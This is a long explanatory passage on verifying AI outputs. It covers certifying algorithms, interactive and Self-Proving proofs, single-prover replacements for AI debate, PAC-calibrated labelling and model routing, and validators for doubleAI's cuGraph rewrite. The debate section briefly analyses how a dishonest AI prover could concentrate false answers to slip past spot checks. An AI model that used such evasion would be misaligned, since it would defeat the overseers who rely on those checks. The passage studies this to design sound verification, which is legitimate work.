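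Checking takes more computation than the definition suggests. The checker's own arithmetic grows very slowly with the size of the exponent, but it calls the program many times, and each call is a full computation. With those calls included, checking the answer takes far more computation than computing the power again.

Checking an answer can take much less computation when evidence is supplied with it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys algorithms that output such evidence, as the self-certifying sorting program does. One example is equivalent to seating guests at two tables so that no two enemies share a table. If a seating exists, the seating itself is the evidence. If none exists, the algorithm outputs a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom is an enemy of the next. The guests would have to alternate between tables around the ring, which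 is impossible with an odd number. The host can check either piece of evidence without knowing how the algorithm found it.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, the checker chooses questions, and the answers are the evidence. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped. If the colours differ, she can always tell. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore convince him that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

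Formally, an interactive proof system has a prover, which may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, which must be efficient and can make random choices. They exchange messages about an input x and a proposed output y, then the verifier accepts or rejects. The system is complete if some honest prover can always convince the verifier of a correct output. It is sound, with soundness error s, if no prover can convince the verifier of a wrong output with probability greater than s. Both conditions apply to every input, so neither depends on a test distribution.

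In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, even if solving it takes an extremely long time. The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, so practical use also requires a prover that can produce the answers with the computing power available.

### Training a model to prove its answers

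Amit and colleagues propose training the model as the prover, and they call the result a Self-Proving model. It outputs an answer and then tries to prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. People have written the verifier by hand for that type of problem and proved it sound. In the paper's example, a student named Bob can't tell whether the answer 42 is right. If the verifier accepts, Bob can trust this particular answer. If it rejects, he can ask the model again or look for a better model.

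The experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. As evidence, the model supplies two integers, here 1 and −1. The verifier computes 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. This is enough because every common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so none can be larger than 53. If the model answered 51, the verifier would reject it whatever integers the model supplied.

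Amit and colleagues trained small models of 6.3 million parameters on pairs of integers up to 10,000. In Transcript Learning, a model learns to imitate examples of correct answers with valid proofs. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, it writes its own answers and proofs, and the training algorithm reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time, so Amit and colleagues used Transcript Learning first. In a third method, Annotated Transcript Learning, the examples also show intermediate steps of the calculation. They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs:

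| Training method | Correct answer | Correct answer with valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Proving an answer was harder than finding it. After plain Transcript Learning, the verifier rejected about 40 percent of the model's outputs, and nearly all of those had the correct answer but a faulty proof. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Annotated examples were by far the most efficient remedy. Training on them took about 75 minutes per run, while the run with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor. The models trained on them also proved answers that required more steps than the examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

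The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every prover, including one that knows the verifier's code. The success rates in the table, which Amit and colleagues call each model's Verifiability, are averages over a distribution of inputs. If users switch to harder pairs of numbers, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the verifier will not accept more wrong ones. With a PAC certificate, the same shift could let wrong answers through unnoticed. Soundness also makes the verifier safe to train against, because a model cannot learn to prove a false answer when the soundness error is zero.

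The experiment is a modest test of the theory. The verifier sends no queries and uses no randomness, so the proof is a certificate of the kind McConnell and colleagues describe. The extended Euclidean algorithm produces it reliably without machine learning. Each new type of problem would need its own verifier and, with current methods, its own model. Where example proofs are hard to find, Amit and colleagues suggest choosing a solution first and constructing a problem to fit it, but they warn that a model may then learn the patterns of the construction instead of a general skill.

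### One prover instead of a debate

Many tasks for AI systems depend on human judgment, which nobody can write down as a program. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate for such tasks in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a person less capable than either model judges the result. Debate relies on the two models having similar abilities and on one of them being truthful, which requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest model may also be able to build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

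*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) proposes replacing the two debaters with a single prover. It uses doubly-efficient interactive proofs, in which an honest prover needs only a feasible (polynomial) amount of computing and the verifier needs far less, little more than the time it takes to read the input. The paper's example is a long legal contract written by a language model. Having an expert read every passage would be too expensive, so the aim is to use a small number of expert judgments to establish that the contract is acceptable.

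Someone must first express the task as a circuit, an explicit computation made of simple logical steps. The circuit can also query an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings are unknown, such as a human expert or a large database. For the contract, the circuit could query the expert about each passage and combine the answers into a verdict. Ordinary interactive proofs don't cover such circuits because these proofs require a full mathematical description of the computation, and no such description exists for the expert's judgment.

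Chen and colleagues give several protocols. The simplest to describe works in four steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
3. It proves, with an established cryptographic method, that the circuit gives the claimed verdict when it uses the recorded answers.
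4. The verifier picks random places in the record, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the real oracle.

The spot checks can't find every false answer, so the protocol requires the computation to be robust, meaning that the verdict stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the prover falsifies no more than that, the verdict is still correct. If it falsifies more, the number of spot checks needed to catch it follows from the same formula as in PAC testing. With ε = 1 percent, 300 expert judgments catch the prover with 95 percent probability, whether the full computation needs ten thousand judgments or ten million. The verifier samples from a record that already exists, so, unlike in PAC testing, nobody has to guess the distribution of future inputs.

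This protocol is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but it takes many more rounds of messages, and it needs more expert judgments when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Unlike debate, these proofs don't rely on a second model being present, equally capable or truthful, but they do require the robustness condition. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that single-prover proofs of this kind can't exist for all computations with an oracle. If the verdict depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all.

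The contract may be such a case. If every passage must be acceptable, one false answer about one bad passage changes the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by taking the majority answer of several people, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on one passage. With five opinions on each of 10,000 passages, three false answers out of 50,000 are enough to hide a bad passage. To find one of them with 95 percent probability, the verifier would need more than 30,000 random checks, which is more than three times the number of judgments needed to ask once about every passage. The method works better for looser standards. If a contract needs 95 percent of its passages to be acceptable and only 90 percent are, the prover would have to falsify about 5 percent of the answers to make it pass, and spot checks would soon expose it.

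For computations that are not robust, Chen and colleagues give a protocol that queries the oracle only once. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a single random point almost always reveals a false record. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to convert human judgment into one.

These results are theorems, and Chen and colleagues report no experiments with AI models. Their protocols also treat the expert's answers as correct by definition, whereas *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human verifiers who make mistakes.

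### Where such checks exist

*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under certain assumptions, every fully specified computation has a short certificate that it was done correctly. In practice, the limit has been the amount of computing needed to produce the certificate. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such proof systems, found that the prover's workload restricted them to fairly small computations. By November 2026, *Sable* (2026) had provided a proof system for the exact output of large language models. If its hash function behaves like a random one, a prover has less than a one in 10^31 chance of passing off a false output each time it evaluates the hash.

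However, such a proof only shows that a given program ran as written. It doesn't compare the program with a specification, as Woodcock and colleagues explain. The faulty merge sort that returns [2, 1] unchanged could therefore come with a valid proof. Likewise, *Sable* can show that a server ran the stated model on the user's question, but the model's answer may still be wrong.

To certify the answer itself, the verifier needs a precise definition of a correct answer, and usually some structure in the problem that makes checking take less computation than solving. Freivalds' check relies on matrix multiplication spreading an error into a random combination of columns, and the exponentiation checker relies on the rule for adding exponents. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory algorithms course, but they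 note that many other problems have none and that finding a suitable certificate is still an art. They also prove that every deterministic program can be made to certify its outputs in a weak sense without becoming much slower, but the construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which new code from an AI system lacks.

Freivalds' check only partly applies to optimized GPU code. Matrix multiplication is one of the most common operations in such code, but a fast kernel often merges it with other operations and returns only the final result. If a later operation is nonlinear, the check requires the intermediate product, which the kernel doesn't output.

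Most engineering tasks fit these methods less well because they lack a precise definition of correctness. For example, no equation defines whether a redesigned program will be easier to maintain. But some tasks contain parts that a verifier can check. Analysing a bridge may require solving thousands of linear equations, and substituting the solution back into them is much faster than solving them again. This shows whether the solution satisfies the equations, but an engineer still has to judge whether the equations describe the bridge and the loads it will carry.

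## Guarantees calibrated on a small number of expert labels

For many tasks, an expert's judgment is the only check available. An experienced engineer can read a bug report and say whether it describes a security flaw, even if nobody can write a program that does the same. Expert judgments are slow and expensive, so several methods use a few of them to control errors in a much larger set of AI outputs.

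### Choosing which AI labels to keep

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives such a method for labelling a fixed dataset. Suppose a company wants to mark each of 10,000 bug reports as a security flaw or an ordinary fault. A language model labels every report and attaches an uncertainty score to each label. The company keeps the model's labels where the uncertainty is below a threshold and sends the other reports to experts. It wants at most 5 percent of the final labels to differ from the labels experts would have given, with 95 percent confidence, so ε and δ are both 0.05.

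If the company knew all the expert labels, it could set the threshold exactly. It would go through the reports from least to most uncertain, count the model's errors, and stop before the 501st. Suppose the model makes 350 errors on the first 7,000 reports and is wrong on one report in four after that. The 501st error then comes at about report 7,600, so the experts would label the remaining 2,400.

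In reality the company has to estimate the errors from a sample. Let L(u) be the number of wrong AI labels with uncertainty at most u, divided by the size of the whole dataset. The method has three steps:

1. Experts label a random sample, say 500 reports.
2. For each possible threshold u, the company computes an upper confidence bound from the sample. This is a number that L(u) exceeds with probability at most δ.
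3. The company raises the threshold until the bound exceeds ε, and experts label every report from that point on.

With the usual normal approximation, 18 errors in the sample of 500 give a bound of 4.97 percent, and 19 errors give 5.2 percent. The company therefore stops at the 19th error, when the observed rate is still below 4 percent. In a typical sample, the 19th error comes near report 7,100. The experts then label about 2,900 reports above the threshold, in addition to about 350 sampled reports below it. The company pays for about 850 more expert labels than if it had known the errors in advance.

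The company compares thousands of thresholds on the same sample, but it doesn't need the union bound, which requires a larger sample when a critic tests many proposals on the same inputs. Raising the threshold can only add errors, so there is one critical threshold, the lowest at which L(u) exceeds ε. The company keeps too many AI labels only if it gets past this threshold, which requires the bound there to be at most ε even though L(u) is higher. A valid bound is too low at that single threshold with probability at most δ.

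The guarantee holds however good or bad the model and its uncertainty scores are, though poor scores mean more work for the experts. The proof also doesn't assume that the reports come from any distribution, because the only randomness is in the company's own sampling. As a result, the guarantee covers only these 10,000 reports.

### How many expert labels the method saves

Candès and colleagues tested the method on datasets that already had expert labels, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with δ = 0.05. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the results for four of the datasets were:

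| Task | AI model | Error if AI labels everything | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 13.8% |
| Misinformation in short texts | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Objects in ImageNet photographs | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 59.6% |

On all four, the total error stayed below 5 percent in at least 95 percent of the runs. The number of expert labels saved depends heavily on how well the uncertainty scores pick out the errors. The method saved fewer labels on misinformation than on global warming, even though GPT-4o made fewer errors on misinformation. Both models are now old, and a more accurate model with equally good scores would save more.

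A fixed cut-off is less dependable. Keeping every label whose stated uncertainty was below 10 percent gave a total error of 3 percent on the news articles but 10 percent on the global warming headlines.

The method also works when a label is a measurement. In the protein experiment, the AI labels were structures predicted by AlphaFold and the expert labels were structures determined in the laboratory. The loss was the mean squared deviation between the two. Two laboratory structures of the same protein differ by about 0.36 on this measure, while AlphaFold's predictions had an average loss of 3.58. With a tolerance of 0.36, the method avoided the need for 20 percent of the laboratory structures, but the error was 0.367, slightly above the limit. With a tolerance of 1.0, it avoided the need for 34 percent. This experiment used the normal approximation, which is accurate only for large samples.

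Combining models can save many more expert labels than using one model. On the news articles, using only GPT-4o saved 14 percent of the expert labels, and using only Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 8 percent. When Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between the two models for each article and to re-estimate the uncertainty, the saving rose to 42 percent. Training the router requires some expert-labelled examples of its own.

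The error tolerance applies to the whole dataset, in which every expert label counts as correct. When only 14 percent of the labels come from the AI model, a 5 percent tolerance allows more than a third of the AI labels to be wrong. Someone who plans to use the AI labels separately therefore needs a limit on the error among those labels.

### Using a stronger model as the expert

The expert can also be another AI model. A reasoning model is usually more accurate than a fast model that answers immediately, but it costs more to run. *PAC Reasoning* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fast model's answer when its uncertainty is below a threshold and calls the reasoning model otherwise. This method, PAC-efficient routing, is separate from the PAC-reasoning framework of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, despite the shared name.

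Calibration works much as it does for labels. Both models answer a set of calibration questions, and the threshold rises until the upper bound on the loss exceeds ε. But this guarantee covers future questions, so the calibration questions must be independent draws from the same distribution. The bound must also account for chance in which questions were sampled, and resampling the same 300 questions a thousand times doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

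Zeng, Huang and colleagues tested the method with two small Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With a tolerance of 3 percent, the router called the reasoning model on 21 percent of the questions and saved 38 percent of the tokens, with an average loss of 2.1 percent. Setting the threshold from the sample average, without a margin for chance, gave a loss of 3.5 percent. The saving varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over 100 repetitions, and it does not account for calibration.

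The loss compares the router with the reasoning model. On mathematics problems, the router's answer counts as a loss only if it is wrong and the reasoning model's answer is right. A router that meets the 3 percent tolerance therefore solves at least 77 percent of the problems if the reasoning model solves 80 percent, but it may solve as few as 47 percent if the reasoning model solves only half.

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the loss is the difference in meaning between the two models' answers, measured by an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers. If both models make the same mistake, the loss is close to zero. It may also be close to zero for two engineering reports that differ only in one load figure, even if whether the structure stands depends on that figure. The guarantee limits how much the user loses by using the cheaper model instead of the stronger one,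 so the quality of the answers still depends on the stronger model.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that 10 percent of the questions a router receives concern structural safety. The router loses 60 percent of the answers on these questions and 2 percent on the rest. Its average loss is 7.8 percent, so it meets a tolerance of 8 percent even though it fails on most of the safety questions, which matter most.

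*Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found this problem on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The average loss was 6 percent, within the 8 percent tolerance, but error control by group had a gap of 10.3 percentage points. The largest puzzles were among those with high error rates.

They fixed this by calibrating a separate threshold for each group, which reduced the gap to zero. When nobody has defined the groups, the method forms them by clustering questions with similar uncertainty scores. Each group has fewer calibration questions than the whole set, so its bound needs a wider margin. On ZebraLogic, the token saving fell from 28 to 11 percent with one uncertainty score but hardly changed with another. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the saving rose from 9 to 14 percent with the first score. Separate thresholds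 can increase the saving because they let the router use the fast model more often in groups where that model does well.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies to each group separately, with a failure probability of δ for each. With ten independently calibrated groups and δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one group exceeds its tolerance can reach about 40 percent. Using δ/10 for each group limits this chance to at most 5 percent, by the union bound.

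A stronger guarantee would hold for every individual question. Zeng and Jing (2025) show in *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* that, under such a guarantee, the router may use the fast model with probability at most δ, over the draw of the calibration sample, on almost every question where the fast model's loss exceeds the tolerance. In principle, the router could still use the fast model on all other questions, but it would have to tell the two kinds apart. A new question has usually never appeared in the calibration sample, so the calibration results are no evidence about it unless one assumes that similar questions behave alike. Without that assumption, the router has to call the stronger model almost always to be safe, and the saving disappears.

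Guarantees for groups are still possible. Zeng and Jing construct a router that, with high probability, meets its limit in every group at once, provided the user fixes the groups before calibration and none is too rare. Calibrating for rare groups requires a large sample. If a group makes up 1 percent of questions, a random sample must contain about 30,000 questions to include 300 from it.

### Checking a model that someone else trained

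The number of expert labels needed depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a client pays a company to train a model that predicts equipment failures. To estimate the model's error rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the client needs about 740 labelled examples. This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, and is the same for a simple rule and a huge neural network.

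Finding out whether the company did a good job is much harder. An error rate of 15 percent may be excellent if the failures are hard to predict, or poor if a better model of the same type would reach 5 percent. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defines PAC verification for this problem. As in other interactive proofs, an untrusted prover, here the company, exchanges messages with a verifier, here the client. A model is good enough if its error rate is within ε of the best in a given class of models. An honest company must be able to convince the client with high probability, and any company must have only a small probability of getting a worse model accepted. A cryptographic proof that the training ran as promised wouldn't be enough, because the company might have trained on skewed data.

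The number of labels required depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points to which models in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no labels. For example, rules that raise an alarm whenever a temperature exceeds some cut-off can give either label to a single reading. With two readings, no cut-off raises an alarm for only the lower one, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules that raise an alarm inside any of k temperature ranges have a VC dimension of 2k. Learning a nearly optimal model takes a number of labelled examples proportional to the VC dimension, d.

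Mutreja and Shafer (2026) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the client needs at least √d/ε² labelled examples, up to constants, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution perfectly. If d is 10,000, verification can therefore reduce the number of examples by at most a factor of about 100.

The proof uses d points to which the class can give any combination of labels. In one case, the labels are fair coin flips, so every model is wrong half the time. In the other, each point slightly favours one label, and the favoured label varies from point to point, so the best model does a little better. A client who sees each point only once can't tell the cases apart, because every label looks like a coin flip. The client needs to see some points more than once, and by the birthday paradox repeats become likely only after about √d draws.

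For alarm rules with k ranges, Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol in which the number of examples the client needs grows only with √k. The company divides the temperature scale into many short segments and reports how often each label occurs in each segment. The client checks this summary against a small sample of its own and can then use it to find a good rule. An honest company needs far more data than the client, and its requirement grows with k². *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) extends verification to rules built from separate rectangles in several dimensions.

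Such savings are not always available. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class for which verification takes almost as many examples as learning, at least when the accepted model must belong to the class. But *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) shows that a client can need fewer than √d examples if each input has one fixed label and the prover has unlimited computing power. Expert judgments often violate the fixed-label condition, since two experts may label the same output differently.

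Alarm rules and rectangles are far simpler than a language model. A client buying a language model can more realistically measure its error rate on new expert labels and decide whether that rate is acceptable, without checking whether a better model exists.

### Learning a validator from labelled outputs

Expert labels can also be used to train a verifier that later works without the experts. Balcan and colleagues extend their sample-size result for such verifiers to infinite classes with a finite VC dimension. The number of expert-marked solutions needed then grows with the VC dimension times the logarithm of the maximum solution length, so raising that maximum from 100 steps to 10,000 only doubles this part of the requirement.

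Learning a verifier that accepts no faulty solutions can take far more examples, in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers. In the construction behind this result, all possible solutions to one problem are divided into, say, 1,000 groups, and each of 1,000 candidates rejects exactly one group. One candidate is right, and the learner sees only correct solutions. Each example rules out at most one candidate, so after 500 examples at least 500 remain, and the learner can't tell which is right. It could accept only solutions that all the remaining candidates accept, but it would then reject every group it had not yet seen.

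The same cautious strategy works well when the candidate verifiers have more structure. Suppose solutions use steps from a list of 20 axioms, some of them invalid, and each candidate allows a different subset, so there are more than a million candidates. The learner allows exactly the axioms that have appeared in correct solutions, so it never allows an invalid one. It may reject a correct solution that uses a rare axiom, but the number of examples it needs grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates. Balcan and colleagues show that this works for any class of verifiers in which requiring two verifiers to both accept gives another verifier in the class.

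In practice, a language model can write the candidates. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start with outputs labelled correct or incorrect and have a language model write several small sets of Python checks. In a second call, the model examines cases where a set accepted a wrong output or rejected a correct one, and in a third, it revises the checks. After 20 rounds of search, the method returns the best set, which had one to six checks in every experiment.

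Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of correct outputs that the checks accept. On GPT-4.1's outputs for ComplexFuncBench, a test of multi-step calls to software tools, the search raised the score of checks written by GPT-5.4 from 30 to 85 out of 100. On outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same checks scored 50, no better than before the search. Other sets of checks transferred well, and some scored higher on the second model's outputs than on the first's.

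These scores carry no PAC guarantee. The search used the same labelled outputs that gave the first set of scores, so the checks may partly fit those examples. An F1 score also doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. Checks can score 80 by accepting only correct outputs but rejecting a third of the correct ones, or by accepting every correct output along with enough wrong ones to make up a third of all accepted outputs.

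Once the checks are final, experts can supply the missing guarantee by judging 300 new outputs that the checks have accepted. If all 300 are correct, the rule for testing a finished program gives 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of accepted outputs are wrong. This holds however long the search took, but only while the outputs come from the same source. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also gave GPT-4.1 the checks as tools for testing its drafts, which raised its accuracy on an instruction-following test from 35 to 52 percent. Using the checks this way changes the outputs, so the 1 percent limit would no longer apply.

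### Changing inputs and mistaken experts

These guarantees require future items to resemble the calibration items, except when the task is to label a fixed dataset. Zeng, Huang and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating a router on MATH-500 and then replacing 10 to 30 percent of the test questions with harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The fast model's uncertainty was higher on the harder problems, so the router called the reasoning model more often. This kept the average loss within the tolerance but reduced the token saving. If the fast model answered new questions wrongly but with low uncertainty, the router would keep those answers and the loss could exceed the tolerance.

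The bound Cε for changed inputs applies here too, but C, the largest factor by which any question can become more likely in use than in calibration, is hard to know for engineering work. An AI system is most valuable when it proposes designs unlike earlier ones, but old expert labels are the weakest evidence about those designs. Replacing the model also changes the outputs and their uncertainty scores, so the user has to calibrate again.

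The other requirement is that the expert labels are right. In the bug-report example, the company limits disagreement with its experts to 5 percent. If the experts are wrong on 4 percent of the reports, up to 9 percent of the final labels may be wrong, and a larger calibration sample doesn't reduce the experts' error rate. Errors that the model and the experts share are especially hard to notice. If a report describes a security flaw so subtle that both label it an ordinary fault, the calibration counts the model's label as correct. A second expert who labels the same reports independently would expose some of these errors, but would probably miss the subtlest flaws too.

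## A developer's demonstration: rewriting a graph library

Checking a program's outputs doesn't require expert labels if someone can write a validator for the problem. In March 2026 the company doubleAI applied this idea by having its AI system WarpSpeed rewrite cuGraph, NVIDIA's GPU library for analysing graphs, which are networks of vertices and the edges between them, such as people and their friendships. According to doubleAI, NVIDIA's engineers had refined the library for about a decade. WarpSpeed wrote 192 sets of kernels for each of three GPU types, the A100, L4 and A10G. doubleAI released the new version as a replacement that users can install without changing their own code. The company reported a mean speedup of 3.6 times and judged every algorithm correct.

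Shashua runs doubleAI and Shalev-Shwartz is its chief technology officer (Schweiger, 2026, *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA's GPU Code*), so the company is directly linked to their PAC-reasoning framework. The company describes a verification method that combines an input generator, which searches for challenging test inputs, with a validator that works from a description of the problem.

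### Why comparison with the old library fails

Many graph problems have several correct answers, as sorting does when there are ties. The alternative of using the old library as a reference implementation could therefore reject correct outputs that differ from the old library's.

Community detection is a good example. The task is to divide a graph into groups with many edges inside them and few between them. The usual measure of quality is modularity, which compares the share of edges inside the communities with the share expected if the same vertices had their edges placed at random. For a graph with m edges, it is

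Q = Σ [ e_c / m − (d_c / 2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the communities, e_c is the number of edges inside community c, and d_c is the number of edge ends attached to its vertices. Passos, Carlini and Trani (2026), in *Accelerating Dynamic Graph Clustering on GPU Architectures with cuGraph*, note that maximising modularity is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently on every graph. Programs therefore use shortcuts that find good partitions, and two good programs can return different ones.

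The same program can return different results on the same input. A cuGraph user ran the library's version of Leiden, a popular community detection algorithm, ten times on one graph of 75,000 vertices. Eight runs returned one partition, and two returned another with slightly higher modularity (0.901 instead of 0.899). In *More repeatability questions for cugraph.leiden*, the cuGraph developer ChuckHastings (2024) traced the difference to the order in which parallel threads add numbers. A 32-bit number holds only about seven digits, so adding 0.4 to 10 million leaves 10 million. Doing this ten times in a row never changes the total, but adding the ten small numbers together first raises it by 4. In one cuGraph run, two communities tied as the best choice for a vertex. In another, one of them scored lower by about one part in 500,000, so the vertex went to a different community, which changed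 the decisions that followed.

Switching to 64-bit numbers removed the variation on this graph, though ChuckHastings expected it to return on much larger ones. NVIDIA's *How to Accelerate Community Detection in Python Using GPU-Powered Leiden* explains that Leiden programs also use random numbers, so their results differ slightly between runs. WarpSpeed's code has another source of variation, a deliberate data race in which threads access the same memory without coordinating.

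The old library also has bugs. Leiden improves on an earlier algorithm, Louvain, which can move a vertex out of a community even when that vertex is the only link between two halves. The halves are then disconnected but still count as one community. *From Louvain to Leiden*, the 2018 paper that introduced Leiden, proves that Leiden's communities are always connected. But when Sahu (2023), in *GVE-Leiden*, tested several implementations on large real graphs, about one in 15,000 of cuGraph's communities was disconnected on average. Sahu thought implementation errors were the probable cause. Comparison with cuGraph would penalise a new program for getting these communities right.

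Replacing cuGraph with a more trusted reference helps only partly. Sahu found no disconnected communities in the original Leiden program's output, but had to change the program's settings for some of the largest graphs. With the usual settings, the benefit of separating two disconnected parts was so small relative to the size of the graph that rounding nearly erased it.

Since the theorem guarantees connected communities, a validator can check for them. For each community, it starts at any vertex, follows edges that stay inside the community, and confirms that it reaches every member. The check is exact and takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but it finds the bug only if a test graph triggers it. If cuGraph's failure rate per community were the same on small graphs, a graph with ten communities would expose the bug about once in 1,500 runs, and a set of 300 such tests would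 miss it about 82 percent of the time.

### How far apart two correct PageRank results can be

doubleAI's treatment of PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, shows how a validator can allow for legitimate differences. Imagine a reader who follows a random link from the current page with probability α, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run, so all the scores add up to 1.

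Programs usually start with a guess at the scores and update it repeatedly. Each update passes a share α of every page's score along its links and spreads the rest over all pages. The program stops when an update changes the scores by a total of no more than a threshold τ across all pages. The result is an approximation, so a validator needs a bound on how far a correct result can be from the exact scores.

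Let D be the total difference between the program's scores and the exact ones. One more update would change the program's scores by at most τ. It would leave the exact scores unchanged, because they are already in balance. An update also shrinks the difference between any two sets of scores to at most α times its previous size, since only that share moves along the links. The original difference D is therefore at most τ + αD, and rearranging gives

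D ≤ τ / (1 − α).

Two correct programs can err in opposite directions, so their results can differ by up to 2τ/(1 − α). With α = 0.85 and τ = 10^-6, this is 2 × 10^-6 / 0.15, or about 1.33 × 10^-5. A tester who used the stopping threshold τ as the tolerance could reject correct programs, because τ is less than a thirteenth of this difference.

Such differences can occur even on a tiny graph. Suppose pages A and B link only to each other, and so do C and D. Each page's exact score is 0.25. If a program starts with too much of the score on A and B, each update removes only 15 percent of the remaining excess. The program stops once the amount removed falls below the threshold, though several times that amount remains. A program that starts with too much on C and D stops with the opposite error, so the two results can differ by more than ten times the threshold.

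The tester also has to know how each program applies its threshold. NVIDIA's version has a default of 10^-5, according to the RAPIDS documentation for *cugraph.pagerank*, which raises the allowance to 1.33 × 10^-4. The default for *pagerank* in NetworkX, a widely used Python library, is 10^-6, but according to the documentation for an older version, the program multiplies this number by the number of pages in the graph. With 1,000 pages, the true threshold is then 0.001 and the allowance about 0.013. With a million pages, the threshold is 1, as large as all the scores combined, so a comparison would be meaningless.

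Even with the right allowance, a test can miss errors on large graphs. A page with no incoming links has a score of about 0.15 divided by the number of pages. With a million pages, that is 1.5 × 10^-7, so a bug could set 80 such scores to zero and still stay within the allowance of 1.33 × 10^-5. On a graph of 100 pages, a single such error would be more than a hundred times the allowance. Small test graphs are therefore better for catching this kind of bug, unless it appears only when the graph is large.

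A more direct check needs no second program. The validator applies one update to the output, using more precise arithmetic, and checks that the scores change by at most τ. This would catch the 80 missing scores, because the update would restore them and change the total by at least 1.2 × 10^-5. Starting from equal scores, a program may need about 90 updates to reach the threshold, so checking the answer can take about a ninetieth of the computing needed to find it. A user could therefore check every PageRank output, as with self-certifying sorting, instead of relying on an error rate.

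### Test graphs with known communities

No comparable check exists for community detection. A validator can easily calculate the modularity of a partition, but that score doesn't show whether a much better partition exists. doubleAI therefore generates graphs with a planted partition. The generator assigns the vertices to groups, then adds edges so that vertices in the same group are more likely to be connected. The validator can then compare the program's output with a partition of known quality.

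Suppose the generator puts 1,000 people into ten groups of 100 and gives each person, on average, 16 links inside the group and 4 outside. About 80 percent of the edges are then inside groups, and each group has a tenth of the edge ends, so the planted partition's modularity is 0.8 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.7. A program that puts everyone in one community scores 0, and one that merges the groups in pairs scores about 0.62. Both scores are clearly below 0.7, so the validator can reject these results.

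The validator should compare modularity rather than membership, because the planted groups may not have the highest modularity. Suppose 30 teams of five people are arranged in a ring, with links between all teammates and one link between neighbouring teams. Treating each team as its own community gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring teams in pairs raises it to 0.888. A program that returns the 15 pairs has done what the task asked, even though it has found none of the planted teams. Passos and colleagues describe the general problem, known as the resolution limit, in which the partition of a large graph with the highest modularity may merge small communities, however distinct they are.

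The planted groups must also be strong enough to find. According to Passos and colleagues, efficient methods can recover k equal groups only if cλ² is greater than 1, where c is the average number of links per person, λ = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), and s is the share of links inside groups. In the example with ten groups, cλ² is about 12. If only 5 of each person's 20 links were inside the group, it would be about 0.56, and even an excellent program could fail to find the groups. The planted modularity would be only 0.15, and a program might exceed that with a partition unrelated to the groups. Stronger groups avoid this problem, but they are also easier for a mediocre program to find.

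As with PageRank, the validator needs some tolerance, since a correct program may fall slightly short of the planted score. If a bug moves 20 of the 1,000 people into random wrong groups, the modularity drops from 0.70 to about 0.67. A validator that accepts any score within 5 percent of the planted one would pass this program every time.

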